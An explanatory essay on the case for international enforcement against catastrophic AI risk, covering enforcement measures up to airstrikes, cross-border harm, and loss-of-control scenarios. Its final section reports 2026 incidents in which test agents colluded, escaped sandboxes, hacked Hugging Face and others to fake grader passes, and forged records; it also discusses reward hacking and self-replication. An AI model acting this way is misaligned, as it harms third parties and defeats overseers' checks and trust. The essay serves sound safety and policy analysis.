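# Catastrophic AI risk across borders and the case for international enforcement

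## What the argument for international enforcement claims

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), international enforcement means that a group of states forces another state, or its firms, to accept limits on AI development. Its defenders start from the possibility that an AI system from one country could kill people or bring down governments in all the others. Some of them therefore support inspections and trade controls, and a few support air strikes. No treaty providing for such enforcement is in force, though governments already use several of these tools for other purposes.

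### The terms

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose systems, which write software, solve scientific problems and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers train such a system rather than programming its behaviour line by line. An automated process adjusts the model's weights, which are hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, until the results are good. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) stress in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can therefore directly give the finished system a goal. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has warned about AI for two decades. Training the most advanced systems this way also takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and a government can count those chips, block their sale or destroy them.

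Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. This definition is close to the one in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper by the director of the Center for AI Safety, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less capable, with roughly human-level ability across cognitive tasks. Much of the argument concerns ASI, which does not exist, so it relies heavily on forecasts. Some of it concerns people using weaker systems to do harm.

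"Catastrophic" here covers mass death, the collapse of states and human extinction. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 journal article by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, sets the threshold at an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom deliberately chose a threshold below extinction. He wanted to identify what would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures such as mass surveillance or world government, and people might accept those measures to prevent something far less severe than extinction.

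A threat model is a stated chain of steps from a cause, through an actor and a capability, to a harm. In one example, which writers call loss of control, a government that fears falling behind lets AI systems design their own successors. Each generation arrives faster than anyone can check it. One of them then acts against its operators, who cannot stop it, and the damage spreads well past the country that ran the project. The other threat models in this debate are misuse, in which people deliberately turn AI into a weapon, and dominance, in which one state gains so large a lead that the rest can no longer resist it.

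### The ladder of enforcement

Enforcement runs from paperwork to war, and it helps to picture the measures as rungs on a ladder.

Reporting duties are the weakest measure. CeSIA's *International Governance*, a textbook chapter from the French Centre for AI Safety, describes a scheme in which cloud companies tell regulators about very large uses of computing power, and the regulators pass the information to other countries. Reporting doesn't stop anything by itself, but it gives governments the information they would need to target stronger measures.

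Export controls deny a country the inputs it needs to develop AI. In October 2022 the United States began to block China's access to high-end chips and to the software and machines for making them, with help from the Netherlands and Japan, which control key points in the supply chain. CeSIA notes that the United States acted more out of concern about weapons and economic rivalry than about AI safety, so the controls illustrate a tool for enforcement but not the safety argument for using it.

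Sanctions punish the state itself. Scher and colleagues would reserve economic sanctions and visa bans for countries that resist their proposed ban on ASI.

Cyber disruption damages the project from a distance. The standard example is Stuxnet, the malicious code aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment programme, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage rival AI projects similarly. Hackers could quietly degrade a training run so that the finished system performs badly. Since training runs often disappoint anyway, the victim might blame bad luck.

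The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues comes close to allowing the seizure of hardware. It would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. An owner who refused to move a larger cluster would presumably have it seized.

Armed force is the most severe form of enforcement proposed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, brought the idea to a wide audience in a March 2023 article in TIME. In later notes to the article, he cited Israel's 1981 air raid on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent.

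The order is only rough, because a long embargo can hurt more people than a covert hack. Yudkowsky himself writes that enforcing a treaty may mean sanctions that starve families.

### Five premises and a legal question

Different writers put the case differently, and few set it out in full. It comes to five premises:

1. The harm would be catastrophic.
2. It would fall on other states, and not only on the state where it started.
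3. The state where it starts cannot or will not prevent it.
4. The others cannot protect themselves by measures at home.
5. Coercion would reduce the danger by more than it costs.

The argument can hold even if the scale of the harm is uncertain. Scher and colleagues base their case on a roughly 10 per cent chance of extinction, which they say many experts accept. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. Yudkowsky goes much further and expects everyone to die if anyone builds a superhuman AI under present conditions.

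Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a race for superiority would endanger other states however it ends. A state that loses control of its AI endangers everybody, and one that keeps control of a sufficiently powerful AI can dictate to its rivals. Without this premise, other states would have no special standing to intervene. A disaster confined to one country may be terrible, but it gives foreign states a much weaker reason to use force.

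"Cannot or will not" covers two different failures. A government cannot prevent the harm if nobody knows how to make the technology safe, which Scher and colleagues believe is the case for ASI. It will not prevent the harm if it has reasons to gamble. Bostrom illustrates the gamble by supposing that the scientists of the Manhattan Project had calculated a 1 per cent chance that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years of study to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait but feared that Hitler would not, and Bostrom thinks they might have concluded that the test was worth the risk. The distinction matters for enforcement because threats can deter a government from gambling, but a government that cannot make the technology safe has to stop the work altogether.

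Even people who want a ban disagree about how many governments would gamble. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes most refusals to ignorance. It argues that a leader who saw a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone might well go ahead, but would not if they saw near-certain death. On this view, persuasion would be enough for most governments, and force would be for the few that remain unpersuaded.

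The argument for international enforcement depends on the claim that a country cannot adequately protect itself by regulating its own developers or hardening its defences. CeSIA argues that because no country has a monopoly on AI development, a careful state remains exposed to careless ones, and may hesitate to take care if doing so means falling behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would provide about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement against others, would provide perhaps a couple of years. A country could also harden its defences by patching software, stockpiling vaccines and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Scher and colleagues reply that some weapons, possibly including biological ones, are cheaper to use than to stop, and that even where defences eventually succeed, there may be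 a dangerous period before they do.

The last premise is a comparison. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if nobody coerces anyone, *q* the probability if somebody does, *H* the size of the harm, and *C* everything that coercion costs, including the chance that it starts a war. The premise is then that

(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *C*.

When *H* is human extinction, a small difference between *p* and *q* can outweigh a very large *C*, which is why Yudkowsky accepts some risk of a nuclear exchange. But *q* may not be smaller than *p*, because coercion could drive a project underground or spur a rival to work faster. CeSIA cites American export controls on satellite technology in the 1990s, after which the US share of the market fell from 73 to 25 per cent in a decade while China's own capability grew more quickly. Even successful coercion has downsides. Scher and colleagues list some for their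 own plan: useful AI that nobody gets to build, openings for authoritarian abuse, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and the loss of America's lead.

The five premises do not settle whether coercion would be legal. All five could be true of an air strike that international law forbids, and a lawful embargo could still do more harm than good. Yudkowsky concedes to his critics that most international agreements bind only the states that sign them, and he calls an alliance that declares its intent to strike a non-signatory "extraordinary". He still wants the force to be lawful, as a police officer's force is lawful and a mugger's is not. It is far from clear that an alliance can make its force lawful by agreement among its own members. *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, published in October 2026 on the legal blog Future of Citizenship (2026), examines how international law applies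 to the use of force to stop rogue AI.

Stronger enforcement measures also need stronger support for every premise. A reporting rule takes some staff time at a cloud company, and a government can repeal it next year if the worry proves empty, so a plausible case may be enough. An air strike kills people at once and may bring retaliation. To justify one, the attackers would have to know that the work inside a particular building was heading for catastrophe, that the damage would reach them, that the host government had refused to stop it, that milder pressure had failed or would come too late, and that destroying the site would end the project instead of moving it somewhere better hidden. A person can therefore consistently accept the argument as a case for tracking chips but not for bombing them.

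### How the argument took shape

The reasoning is older than AI. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In both cases, the fear was about what a rival could do later.

Bostrom extended the worry from one weapon to invention in general. He imagines humanity drawing new technologies from an urn as coloured balls. Most are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, as might have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its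 "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals, no authority can reliably stop states, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to accept ruin.

The article lists AI as one possible source of a black ball, alongside biological weapons and swarms of killer drones. The passage closest to the enforcement argument is about biology. If a single malicious act could start a pandemic that kills billions, Bostrom writes, a state that refused to install safeguards, even out of respect for its citizens' privacy, would resemble a "failed state" that shelters pirates and terrorists, and other states would have grounds for complaint. This passage contains much of the argument for enforcement, but not the claim that coercion would do more good than harm. Bostrom calls the truth of his hypothesis an open question and declines to say whether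 the benefits of stronger global governance outweigh its dangers. He does say that, in theory, one superpower strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else would be sufficient.

Yudkowsky's article answered an open letter that asked AI companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He had not signed the letter, because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and a record of every graphics processor sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In notes over the following days, he denied proposing nuclear strikes. He explained that the nuclear risk he meant was retaliation by the country under attack, and that he thought the taboo against first use should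 stand. He also wrote that he did not expect anyone to adopt the plan.

Later proposals were closer to policy. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (November 2023) could already cite two Turing Award winners, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as supporters of international action, as well as the UN Secretary-General's support for an AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In March 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues argued that states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, a standoff they named mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). In November 2025 Scher and colleagues published a draft agreement, under American and Chinese leadership, to halt work towards ASI everywhere. The two plans differ over how much a treaty can do, but both assume that a promise to stop is worth little if nobody can enforce it. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It,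 Everyone Dies* concludes more bluntly than either that military force may be necessary against a state that presses ahead, and it cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent.

In 2026 discussion of the subject spread beyond specialist papers, partly because AI agents had begun to attack outside computer systems on their own. On 28 July more than 1,300 employees of the largest AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to work with other states on tools for slowing AI development if necessary. Berliner Zeitung's *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz*, an opinion piece that reports the statement, adds that a pause is possible and fair only if it is binding and verifiable for everyone. The argument for enforcement depends on this condition. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the AI industry to slow down. His rivals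 Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed, but President Trump did not. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." Amodei then warned the UN Security Council that mismanaged AI could endanger all of humanity. According to Common Dreams' *When AI Takes Control of Weapons Systems*, Trump agreed with President Xi of China to open a channel for talks on AI but remained opposed to international regulation.

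Others that autumn supported milder measures. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once ran the international chemical weapons watchdog, wrote that governments had learned to manage the global risks of nuclear weapons and infectious disease, and called for the same with AI (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026). In November, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and independently audit limits on frontier development.

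Military strikes, the most extreme form of enforcement, have defenders with quite different fears. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, has written about what the United States should do if China is about to reach AGI first. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, his options range from sabotage and cyberattack to missiles, which he calls the most dangerous. The headline therefore suggests much more support for bombing than the report it describes. Stokes is concerned about Chinese power, while Yudkowsky would strike the same data center to stop an AI system that he believes nobody could control, and he would want an American one shut down as well.

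The US government has not yet settled its own position. Trump has created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and given it 120 days to assess the risks and recommend a role for the federal government. Its remit reportedly includes how the government should respond to AI incidents. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) urged the force in December to prepare for the worst of these incidents.

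## When a risk crosses a border

The second premise, that the harm would fall on other states, needs scrutiny because almost everything a large country does has some effect abroad. Hardly anyone thinks that such an effect is enough to justify sanctions, let alone an air strike. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) defines an AI harm as cross-border if its impact, scale or chain of causes extends beyond the territory of one state. That definition can cover a false statement about one man, such as an Australian mayor who considered suing the American company OpenAI after ChatGPT wrongly implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. It also covers a medical chatbot that a South-East Asian firm builds on an American model, and an AI system that starts a nuclear war.

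Such a broad definition suits Tran, who writes about compensation for victims, but the argument for coercion applies only to harm that is catastrophic and falls largely on people outside the state where it began. The mayor's injury is far too small to qualify. A government that used AI to massacre its own citizens would cause a catastrophe, but mostly within its own borders. Outsiders might still have grounds to intervene, but those grounds would be the victims' rights rather than the outsiders' own safety.

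### How harm gets from one state to another

There are five main routes, and they call for different defences.

Physical spread is the oldest way a risk crosses a border. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett describes how Chinese authorities kept secret an outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease. The secrecy prevented other countries from defending themselves, and within weeks the disease had spread around the world. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that somebody could release an AI-designed biological or chemical agent far from where it was designed. The model might be trained in one country, the laboratory might be in another, and the first deaths might occur in a third.

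With remote access, the model stays on its owner's servers and people in other countries use it over the internet. Trager and colleagues give propaganda and spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to a particular victim) as examples of harmful uses, and both can reach people in any country. But the owner can still close an account or shut down the service, so the government of the country hosting the model can regulate the service.

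Copying removes that control, because a trained model is a digital file that a thief can move over the internet or on an ordinary storage device. Using a model also takes far less computing power than training one, so many groups that could never have trained the model could use a stolen copy. Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the trained parameters. Trager and colleagues conclude that rules should apply before and during training, because containing a finished model is much harder.

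A shift in the balance of power endangers neighbouring countries even when the system works and its owners keep control of it, because their rival can now coerce or defeat them. Better safety engineering does not help here and may make things worse, since a reliable weapon is more useful than an unreliable one. Trager and colleagues say little about this route because they deliberately leave military AI to separate negotiations, but Hendrycks and colleagues make such a shift in power one of their two main reasons for sabotage.

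Finally, a state with lax rules can undercut the rules of stricter states. The United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* compares this to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast, under another ruler. In Lancieri's model, in *AI regulation*, a government first decides whether to regulate conduct it thinks harms its citizens. Companies then adapt their products or try to evade the rules, and the government either tolerates some evasion or tries to regulate across borders. Trager and colleagues fear a "race to the bottom", in which governments weaken their rules to give their own firms an advantage. They add that in military competition, the states behind the frontier may have the strongest incentive to cut corners.

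Strict rules can spread as well. Tran mentions the "Brussels effect", through which the European Union's AI Act may influence regulation elsewhere. Lax rules are not dangerous by themselves, since a country with no AI law, AI companies or data centres threatens nobody. They matter once dangerous work moves to the country that has them, or once other governments loosen their own rules to keep that work at home.

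For this last problem, Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization, which would certify countries rather than companies. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The organisation could also make enforcement a condition of certification, so a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. The proposal borrows from the bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and money-laundering controls. This is a mild form of enforcement, and it depends on the holdout wanting access to foreign markets, so it might not sway a large state building AI for its own army.

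### Which problems need international rules

Many AI problems cross borders without needing an international answer. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, offer a way of choosing among them. They identify four factors that give states a reason to govern an issue together:

- Cross-border externalities are costs or benefits that fall on people in other countries.
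- Regulatory arbitrage occurs when firms relocate to avoid stricter rules.
- Uneven governance capacity means that some governments are less able than others to regulate the technology.
- Interoperability is a problem when incompatible national standards split up markets or make safety measures less effective.

Dennis and colleagues then apply these factors to nine policy areas covering data, computing power and models. They find strong benefits from international governance in five: oversight of the companies that provide computing power, content provenance (ways of tracing where a text or image came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring, and protocols for managing risk. The benefits are lower or mixed for the other four: data privacy, data provenance (records of where training data came from), chip distribution and the reduction of bias. The Centre for Future Generations' *What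 should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary of the work by a partner in the project, concludes that governments should handle these four nationally or with less international involvement.

Dennis and colleagues rank chip distribution surprisingly low, given how many enforcement plans depend on counting chips and blocking their sale. The ranking is compatible with those plans because it reflects where states gain by governing together. A handful of supplier countries can restrict the supply of chips and chip-making machines without a worldwide arrangement, as the American-led controls on China show.

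A high ranking also does not show that coercion would be justified. Uneven capacity and incompatible standards are good reasons to train regulators and set up committees, but neither by itself puts foreigners in mortal danger. Only externalities, and arbitrage where it makes them worse, bear directly on the second premise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which uses the same four factors, warns that even voluntary coordination limits national sovereignty, leaves less room to experiment with regulation and can involve long negotiations.

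### Why a government may undercount the danger

A simple calculation, not taken from the works cited, shows why this kind of externality matters. Suppose a country has 4 per cent of the world's people, roughly the share of the United States, and one of its AI projects causes human extinction. Other countries would suffer 96 per cent of the deaths, and a government that counts only its own citizens would leave those deaths out. In a world of eight billion people, a 1 per cent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, of which this government would count 3.2 million.

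Barrett describes the same incentive in defence against bioterrorism. Each country gets only a fraction of the global benefit of preventing an attack, and it can't rely on the others to prevent one. He therefore expects governments to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting damage at home, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

The undercount distorts a decision only if the government also expects to keep more than its share of the gains. If the project's benefits spread around the world as evenly as its dangers, the government would underestimate both by the same factor and make the same decision as if it had counted everyone. In a race for AI, it probably expects to keep much of the profit and nearly all of the military advantage.

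Even a government that cared nothing for foreigners would have ample reason to stop a project it expected to cause extinction, because the 4 per cent of people it does count are its entire population. Undercounting therefore does the most damage when the risk seems small enough to take.

### When one holdout is enough

Writers on AI often describe safety as a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful actor. The idea comes from the economics of public goods. A public good is something that nobody can be prevented from enjoying and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Barrett sorts global public goods by how countries' efforts combine to supply them. If *q*₁ to *q*ₙ are the efforts of *n* countries, the world may get:

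- the largest effort, max(*q*₁, …, *q*ₙ), which he calls a best-shot good;
- the total, *q*₁ + … + *q*ₙ, which he calls a summation good; or
- the smallest effort, min(*q*₁, …, *q*ₙ), which is a weakest-link good.

*Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a commentary on climate policy in Resources, illustrates all three. A single country could deflect an asteroid on behalf of everyone. Cuts in greenhouse gases add up wherever they happen. Eradicating smallpox required eliminating it in every country, and the last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977. If health workers there had failed to isolate the patient and vaccinate his contacts, the disease would still exist.

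Smallpox also shows where the comparison with AI is weak. The last country with the disease has a strong incentive to eliminate it, because it can then stop paying for vaccination. Barrett concludes that coordination, with financial help for the poorest countries, should have been enough to eradicate smallpox. The campaign cost about $100 million beyond ordinary disease control and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. The last country developing advanced AI, however, would have no competitors. Its reward for continuing might grow as others stopped, unless its leaders thought the work suicidal.

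That makes a halt to AI look more like a prisoners' dilemma, in which every country prefers a general ban to a free-for-all but would most like to be the only one exempt. Barrett considers enforcement the greatest challenge in such cases. His later book, *Why Cooperate?*, has a separate chapter on "mutual restraint", or agreement on what states ought not to do, and a ban on AI development seems to belong in that category. He also warns that a treaty may be the wrong instrument for a weakest-link good, because success requires everyone to take part.

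Whether AI is a weakest-link problem at all depends on a number. Suppose that *n* projects are under way, that each has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, and that they are independent of one another. Each project avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The table applies this formula to five projects. The values of *p* are purely illustrative, and no source supplies them.

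| Risk from each project | Total risk from five | Risk left if four stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.6% | 2% |
| 20% | 67.2% | 20% |
| 50% | 96.9% | 50% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 90% |

When *p* is 2 per cent, the risks very nearly add up, as pollution does, so a coalition that stops four of the five projects removes almost four-fifths of the danger. When *p* is 90 per cent, stopping four projects achieves very little, and nearly all the benefit comes from stopping the last. The claim that a single holdout defeats the whole effort therefore depends on *p* being high. Yudkowsky, who thinks *p* is very high, is consistent in wanting enforcement against every state. Someone who puts the risk at 2 per cent might reasonably prefer a partial agreement to a war with the one state that refuses, although the remaining 2 per cent would still amount to 160 million expected deaths if the catastrophe were extinction.

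Real projects differ in how careful they are. Suppose that four careful projects each carry a 1 per cent risk and one careless project carries a 20 per cent risk. Their combined risk is about 23 per cent. Stopping the careless project would reduce it to about 4 per cent, while stopping the four careful ones would reduce it only to 20 per cent. A coalition that leaves out the careless project may therefore accomplish little, even when most projects are fairly safe.

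The risks may also not be independent, because projects that use similar methods may share the same flaw. In the extreme case, either all five would fail or none would, and the total risk would be 2 per cent whether there were five projects or one. Stopping four would then gain nothing, however low *p* was.

### Which harms stay at home

Governments have no agreed scale for sorting AI dangers. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes an international system of risk categories, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's scale for rating nuclear accidents. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Schwab, Gomez and colleagues call for thresholds to identify incidents that several countries must contain together. Until such a scale exists, two useful questions about each harm are where most of the victims would be and whether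 their own government could protect them.

A pandemic is the clearest example of a risk that crosses borders. An infected traveller can board a plane before anyone has identified the disease, so no government can count on keeping it out. Estimating how much AI adds to the danger requires separate evidence about what AI systems let people do.

An AI system that escaped its operators would belong in the same category if it could copy itself onto computers abroad and keep running there, because the country that built it could no longer stop it by switching off its own machines. If the system broke its rules but stayed inside one company's network, the problem would still be mainly domestic. Other governments might learn of an escape across borders only after it had happened.

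Job losses from AI fall mainly within the country that deploys it, but they can cross borders, as when a company in one country replaces call-centre workers in another with software. For a poor country that depends on such work, the damage could be severe. But its government can respond with taxes, retraining, subsidies or limits on the use of AI in its own market. Foreign competition has destroyed industries before, and few people think that justifies attacking the competitor.

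The harm from domestic surveillance also stays mainly at home, however oppressive the surveillance becomes. People object to surveillance because of what it does to those under it. That may justify protest or sanctions, but it doesn't make surveillance a threat to other countries' safety. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, which treats the protection of human rights as a global public good, makes a version of the argument that people abroad suffer too when they learn of abuse. Anomaly (2009), in a review of the book, replies that if the harm to outsiders lies in knowing about a massacre, then covering it up would be a public good too, and perhaps a cheaper one.

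An AI-assisted coup is harder to classify as a domestic or cross-border risk. It first harms the country's own citizens, who lose their government and perhaps their freedom. But it can endanger neighbouring countries later. The new rulers may start a war, or the state may collapse and stop doing things that other countries depend on. The Resources commentary gives the example of Somalia, whose government fell in 1991, fourteen years after it had helped to end smallpox. The commentary doubts that the world could eradicate the disease today, with Somalia a failed state. Anomaly reports Barrett's suggestion that a stable community of states might itself be a global public good.

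The reply is correct, but it doesn't by itself make every coup a cross-border risk of the relevant kind. A coup leads to catastrophe abroad only through another event, such as an invasion, and most coups don't lead to one. If the mere possibility of one were enough, almost any change of government could justify coercion from outside. Neighbours can usually wait for signs of danger, and can meanwhile arm themselves, form alliances or help rebuild the state.

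Neighbouring countries may not have time to wait if the plotters take over a state that already has a decisive lead in AI. The plotters could use that lead to threaten other countries as soon as the coup succeeded, though an elected government could do the same. The danger to the neighbours therefore comes from the size of the lead, and the coup matters to them mainly because it changes who holds it.

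## AI systems that escape human control

Roughly five steps separate today's AI systems from a catastrophe in which one of them escapes its operators' control:

1. Training gives the system an aim that its developers did not intend.
2. The system gets into computers or accounts that it has no permission to use.
3. It obtains money or computing power that its operators do not control.
4. Copies of it keep running in other countries after the operators try to shut it down.
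5. It becomes able to disempower people, so that nobody can stop it or undo what it has done.

People who worry about loss of control describe two different scenarios using these steps. In one, the system spreads by copying itself. It need not be cleverer than a good hacker, because the danger comes from the number of copies. It behaves like a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, except that it can work out a new way into each one. Step 4 matters most in this scenario. Geography also matters, because each government has to clear the machines on its own territory, and copies can survive in any country whose government refuses.

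In the other story, an ASI takes over. A system far better than people at planning, persuasion and science might reach step 5 without leaving the data centre where its developers trained it. It could act through networks and people anywhere, so the harm to its victims would be the same wherever it started.

The two scenarios call for enforcement at different times. If copies of an AI were spreading, other states could still respond by pressing a reluctant government to disconnect the machines running them. To prevent a takeover by an artificial superintelligence, those states would have to act before anyone finished building it.

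### Aims that nobody intended

Training rewards a system for results, and a system can learn to collect the reward without doing the intended task. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that kept hitting the same targets for points and never finished the course.

The worry about more capable systems also depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources, less interference and nobody able to switch the system off. A system trained to be very good at reaching difficult goals might therefore seek all three, even though no developer asked it to.

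*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of whether AI systems have eight properties that would make them hard to control. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They judged six properties "weakly plausible", including strategic deception, reward hacking and self-preservation. They judged situational awareness, a system's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in, "weakly implausible". They rated autonomous replication "speculative" because only two studies tested it and their results conflicted.

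These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of a disaster. The most common weakness was an artificial setting. Researchers often couldn't tell whether a model was deceiving them in pursuit of a goal or imitating a pattern their prompt had suggested. Uuk and colleagues also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, yet the verdict was still only "weakly plausible". But the models they covered date from mid-2025 at the latest, and newer ones are more capable.

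Such studies are also limited because no responsible researcher would release a dangerous system onto the internet to find out whether anyone could stop it. In 2026, several companies accidentally did something close to this.

### Agents in other people's computers

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks without supervision, inside sealed-off virtual computers and with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of the tasks may have had no solution. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found one another through an improvised message board, got onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data.

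*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest independent account. Two of the three researchers work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fake a pass. The agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. In their written reasoning, the agents generally recognised that the attack was out of bounds. Most took part anyway, though a few refused. According to OpenAI, its scorer did not make the check the agents were trying to defeat.

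The agents attacked another company in pursuit of a trivial aim, going well past limits that they could describe. They didn't need to hate people or plan to rule them to do this. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff expelled the intruders, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and informed the police, all before they knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI received a security alert on 19 July and connected it with the attack the next day. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning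 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several earlier signs. OpenAI says that in late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet.

OpenAI was able to shut the agents down once it tried. It began stopping the tests on 19 July and later locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible. By then the agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, but nothing in the company's account suggests that a copy of the model was running elsewhere. Activity against Hugging Face had already dropped by 12 July, partly because many of the agents' runs had ended.

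The agents took credentials and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Uuk and colleagues describe a scale, from earlier work by Stix and colleagues, that ranks losses of control by how much harm they do and how hard they are to interrupt. "Deviation" does little harm and is easy to interrupt. "Bounded" loss of control does grave harm but people can end it, and "strict" loss of control does grave harm and is hard to end. The Hugging Face attack was a serious crime by human standards, but on this scale it is much closer to deviation than to strict loss of control.

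The victim independently recorded the attack, so there is no doubt that it happened, but the account of the agents' motives is less certain. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They could not rule out that it had misled them. Some agents had also learned to fake entries in their own records, and the investigators found forgeries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the forgeries they found were small, obvious tests, but they may have missed subtler ones.

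Hugging Face is based in New York, so the year's best-documented attack may have been largely confined to the United States, although the agents took credentials from servers in four regions. Other incidents more clearly crossed national borders. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) lists most of those below, and *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) covers the German case.

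| Incident | Border | How it came to light | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal, 18 June | United States to Australia | Australia's prime minister announced it on 24 September | Access to aggregate health data, but no personal information |
| OpenAI agents took over a German wiki forum | United States to Germany | OpenAI disclosed it weeks later | Misuse of the forum |
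| Agents tried to hack Library and Archives Canada, 28 May and 9 June | Into Canada, from an unproven source | Transluce, a research lab, reported it on 28 September | No sign of a breach |
| Anthropic's models hacked three organisations during tests | Victims unnamed | Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs | Stolen and deleted data, malicious software on real systems |
| Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test, May | Victims unnamed | Google confirmed it in September after a newspaper's inquiry | Unauthorised access |

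Hardly anyone seems to have detected these agents while they were active. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal what happened on the Medicare portal, and the Canadian government heard of its case from a research lab four months after the first attempt. A government cannot defend itself against an intrusion that it learns about months later.

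Anthropic's cases are weaker evidence of unintended aims, because its testers had told the models to break into something. The testers had also mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes four incidents, one of which Anthropic disclosed later than the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems then installed. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped without human intervention. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort, failed, and then read a user's personal information.

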